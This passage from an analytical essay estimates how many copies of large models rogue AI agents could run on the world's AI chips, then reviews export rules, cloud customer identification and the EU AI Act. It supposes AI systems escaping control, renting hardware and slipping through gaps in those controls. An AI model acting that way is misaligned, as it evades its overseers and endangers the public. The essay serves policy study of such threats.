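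Some of the hardware that the largest buyers don't own is probably in China. Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export rules, and assumes that none came from the largest buyers. Subtracting that hardware would leave 1.8 to 3.1 million H100-equivalents for everyone else.

A chip's owner isn't always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, and every company in the first row except Meta runs a large cloud business. In principle, someone could therefore rent far more than 17 per cent of the world's chips. The calculation below still uses the last row, because it covers the chips outside the companies with the most staff to monitor their customers.

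None of these totals includes gaming cards, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only dedicated AI chips. There seems to be no good public estimate of how many gaming cards in use have enough memory for a 27-billion-parameter model, but the number could easily be large. The single batch of rented systems that SMM reported in China contained 6,400 RTX 5090s, and a million of these cards would have as much memory as 400,000 H100s.

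### From chips to copies

Turning the last row into copies of a model takes five assumptions.

1. Newly sold chips take about three months to start work. On that basis Epoch AI estimates that 16 of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. With a six-month delay, it would be about 12 million.
2. Everyone else's share of the running chips is also 17 per cent, or 2.72 million.
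3. An agent, or a person running many agents, gets hold of 1 per cent of those. This figure is only an illustration.
4. One copy of Kimi K3 takes 32 H100-equivalents, as in Hyperstack's setup. The other documented setups range from 16 (sixteen H200s) to 40 (sixteen B200s).
5. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter model takes one H100. The weights fill 16.8 GB at about 4 bits, and the other 63 GB is enough for a long text and the software.

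For Kimi K3, this gives

copies = 16 million × 0.17 × 0.01 ÷ 32 = 850

The table shows what happens when the third assumption changes. The rent uses the late-November market price of $2.95 an hour for an H100.

| Part of everyone else's chips | H100-equivalents | Copies of Kimi K3 | Copies of a 27B model | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,720 | 85 | 2,720 | $8,000 |
| 1% | 27,200 | 850 | 27,200 | $80,000 |
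| 10% | 272,000 | 8,500 | 272,000 | $800,000 |

The middle row would give 1,700 copies of Kimi K3 with the most efficient setup and 680 with the least efficient. The table also relies on chip sales estimates that Epoch AI says could typically be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

A copy can also serve several agents at once. NVIDIA's setups support four agents on 32 H200s or 24 on 16 GB300s. At those rates, 27,200 H100-equivalents would support between about 3,400 and 16,000 agents. The number of agents depends more on how new the chips are than on how many copies fit.

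The supply of hardware and the size of models both keep growing. Sales of new computing capacity have increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's total roughly tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents must have been new that year. At the same growth rate, another 33 million in 2026 would bring the total to about 53 million, and the same small share would then hold about 2,250 copies of Kimi K3. But a stronger model might need more memory. One with 10 trillion parameters would take 5,000 GB at 4 bits, or eight to twelve H100 servers depending on how much spare memory it needs. The original 27,200 H100-equivalents would hold only about 280 to 425 copies of it.

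The cost of renting hardware is probably a tighter limit than the supply. Renting the hardware in the middle row for a year would cost about $700 million, and no published trial has shown an agent earning close to that.

### How many copies would be enough to matter

A person who wants one dangerous answer needs to run only one copy of a model. Puri's simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns needed at most ten old data-centre cards. Who owns the world's chips hardly matters for harms like these, because any row in the table above represents enough hardware to cause them.

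How much hardware the agents need depends on whether they have to compete with AI companies, for example by improving their own models as fast as the companies improve theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total hardware that five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | What 27,200 would be as a share |
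|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.7% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.3% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 2.7% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 4.4% |

To match even SpaceXAI, the agents would need about 23 per cent of everyone else's running chips, and they would need to use them about as well as SpaceXAI does. Many of those chips are in small groups without the fast links that training needs.

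The comparison is less reassuring when made with earlier hardware totals. OpenAI had access to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A stock of 27,200 is about a quarter of that, and would have supported a substantial research effort by the standards of two years ago.

Some harms, such as scamming many people or searching many programs for flaws, fall between these extremes and grow with the number of copies. They have no clear threshold. Eight hundred copies of Kimi K3 would do about ten times as much as eighty, and defenders would have about ten times as much activity to notice.

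Electricity use grows in the same way. By Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave's servers, eight B300s draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly as much as 14 average American homes. If all 27,200 H100-equivalents were H100s, they would draw about 40 megawatts, about as much as 32,000 homes, not counting cooling.

### A position between the two views

Some AI safety researchers accept part of each of the two main views. They think it would be very hard to deny uncontrolled AI systems all hardware, even if governments made a serious effort. Gaming cards and eight-GPU servers are already spread across many countries and owners, and each installation needs little power. But they also think the world could limit such systems to a small part of the supply, far less than a well-funded company uses.

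This claim concerns only systems of roughly human ability. Its supporters don't argue that these systems could take over or cause great damage with the hardware they got. They expect that to require much greater abilities, more resources, or a position of trust people had already given the AI. They also don't claim that rogue systems could get 5 per cent or more of the world's GPUs.

That 5 per cent would be a great deal of hardware. Five per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 is 800,000, which is more than SpaceXAI was using and enough to run 25,000 copies of Kimi K3. That is enough for most harms that depend on running many copies. The middle position is therefore reassuring only if the achievable limit is well below 5 per cent. The rent suggests that it is, at least for systems that cover their own costs.

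Growth in supply supports the claim that the limit could tighten. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have about 136 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and chips sold before 2026 will account for only about 15 per cent of that total. Governments and manufacturers could therefore still decide how carefully to handle most of the chips that will exist in two years. They have much less influence over the chips already sold, which will keep running today's models.

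#### Objections

One objection is that stopping agents from paying for hardware may be easier than it looks, and easier than stopping the crimes that raise the money. The more copies a group of agents runs, the more it has to pay and the more traces it leaves, so sellers and police have more chances to shut it down. Supporters of the middle position reply that these payments would be difficult to stop completely, because many sellers offer eight-GPU machines and many legitimate customers want them. The two sides may not be far apart, since the objection applies best to large operations and the reply to small ones.

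Other critics think the small share makes the threat uninteresting. Rogue systems would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' systems with a tiny fraction of the computing power, while people tried to shut them down. These critics worry more about the millions of AI systems that companies deploy deliberately, some of them in sensitive jobs. This is a strong point as long as the companies keep developing AI at full speed. If they slowed down because of safety concerns, a rogue system that didn't slow down could catch up, and even a modest share of the hardware would matter more.

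For large models, the ownership figures weaken the opposite objection, that an agent very good at breaking into computers might take over more computing power than any AI company has. Five companies hold 71 per cent of the dedicated AI chips, so most of the useful machines are in networks with professional security staff. Home computers are much more numerous, but 49 of them with gaming cards would together produce only about one token a second from Kimi K3. The objection is stronger for small models, because each one fits on a single card and doesn't have to wait for other cards.

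Finally, legitimate customers compete for the same chips. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing faster than supply (Epoch AI, June 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have also been adding hardware faster than the industry as a whole, and together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI hardware at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started at 20 per cent and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would use 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. It calls this calculation naive, and it isn't a forecast. NVIDIA's figures for the quarter to January 2026 suggest the opposite trend, since customers other than its five biggest buyers led the growth in its sales. But if the two companies took most of the supply, anyone else would have to outbid them or use older chips.

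### What the legal controls cover

Keeping rogue systems to a small share would require rules that apply to the hardware they could use. The three best-known controls were each designed for another purpose, and they cover different machines.

| Control | Gaming card at home | Eight-GPU rental | Large cluster | Does it concern running models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules | Only the fastest cards, for some countries | No, as of early 2026 | Yes, if the chips go to a restricted country | Only by limiting who gets chips |
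| US customer identification for clouds (proposed in 2024) | No | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, for foreign customers | It records who the customer is, but the AI reports cover only training |
| EU AI Act training threshold | No | No | Only through the developer of a model trained there | Hardly; the duties fall on the developer |

#### American export rules

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed the restrictions and began to consider licences case by case for chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, estimates that this could allow exports of up to one million chips. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so a million would roughly double what Chinese companies officially owned at the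 end of 2025. A million H200s could hold 62,500 copies of Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had not shipped any H200s under the new licences by the end of January 2026.

The rules depend on a chip's performance and destination. They don't cover most gaming cards, although the 2023 version covered the fastest, so NVIDIA made a slower RTX 4090 for China. They don't stop a person in the United States from buying an H100 server. They also regulated the sale of chips more than their use, so as of early 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent restricted chips in another country.

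American officials have justified the controls partly by the danger of running models. Puri quotes their concern about "both AI training and inference at scale". Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The controls are one likely reason for that gap, along with American companies' much higher spending. A country short of chips can still run a few hundred copies of almost any model, so the controls limit how many copies it can run but do little to stop it from running one.

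#### Customer identification

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A year later the rule was still a proposal, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

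Of the three controls, this one comes closest to covering a rented server. As proposed, it would apply to a foreign customer who rented one node or a thousand. But it would not cover American customers or anyone who owns their hardware, and a cloud company can know a customer's name without knowing which model the customer is running. The proposed reports on AI dealt with training, so a customer who only ran Kimi K3 wouldn't trigger one.

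Identifying customers could still help to limit how much hardware each one rents, because the companies renting it out, or a regulator, could add up each customer's total. This would be practical for most of the supply, since the four biggest cloud companies and CoreWeave together hold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Covering the last few per cent would mean dealing with dozens of smaller companies and many individual owners.

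#### The EU's training threshold

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, so

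tokens needed to cross the threshold = 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × active parameters)

Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Large developers already train on about that much, so Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold. A dense 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion tokens, and most such models are probably under it. The threshold separates the two models in this section's calculation fairly well, although a small model released in 2026 can be more capable than a large one from 2024 that crossed it.

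Moonshot could have duties under the Act because of how it trained Kimi K3, but the threshold places none on a person who downloads the weights and runs them unchanged, regardless of how large their computer is or how many copies they run.
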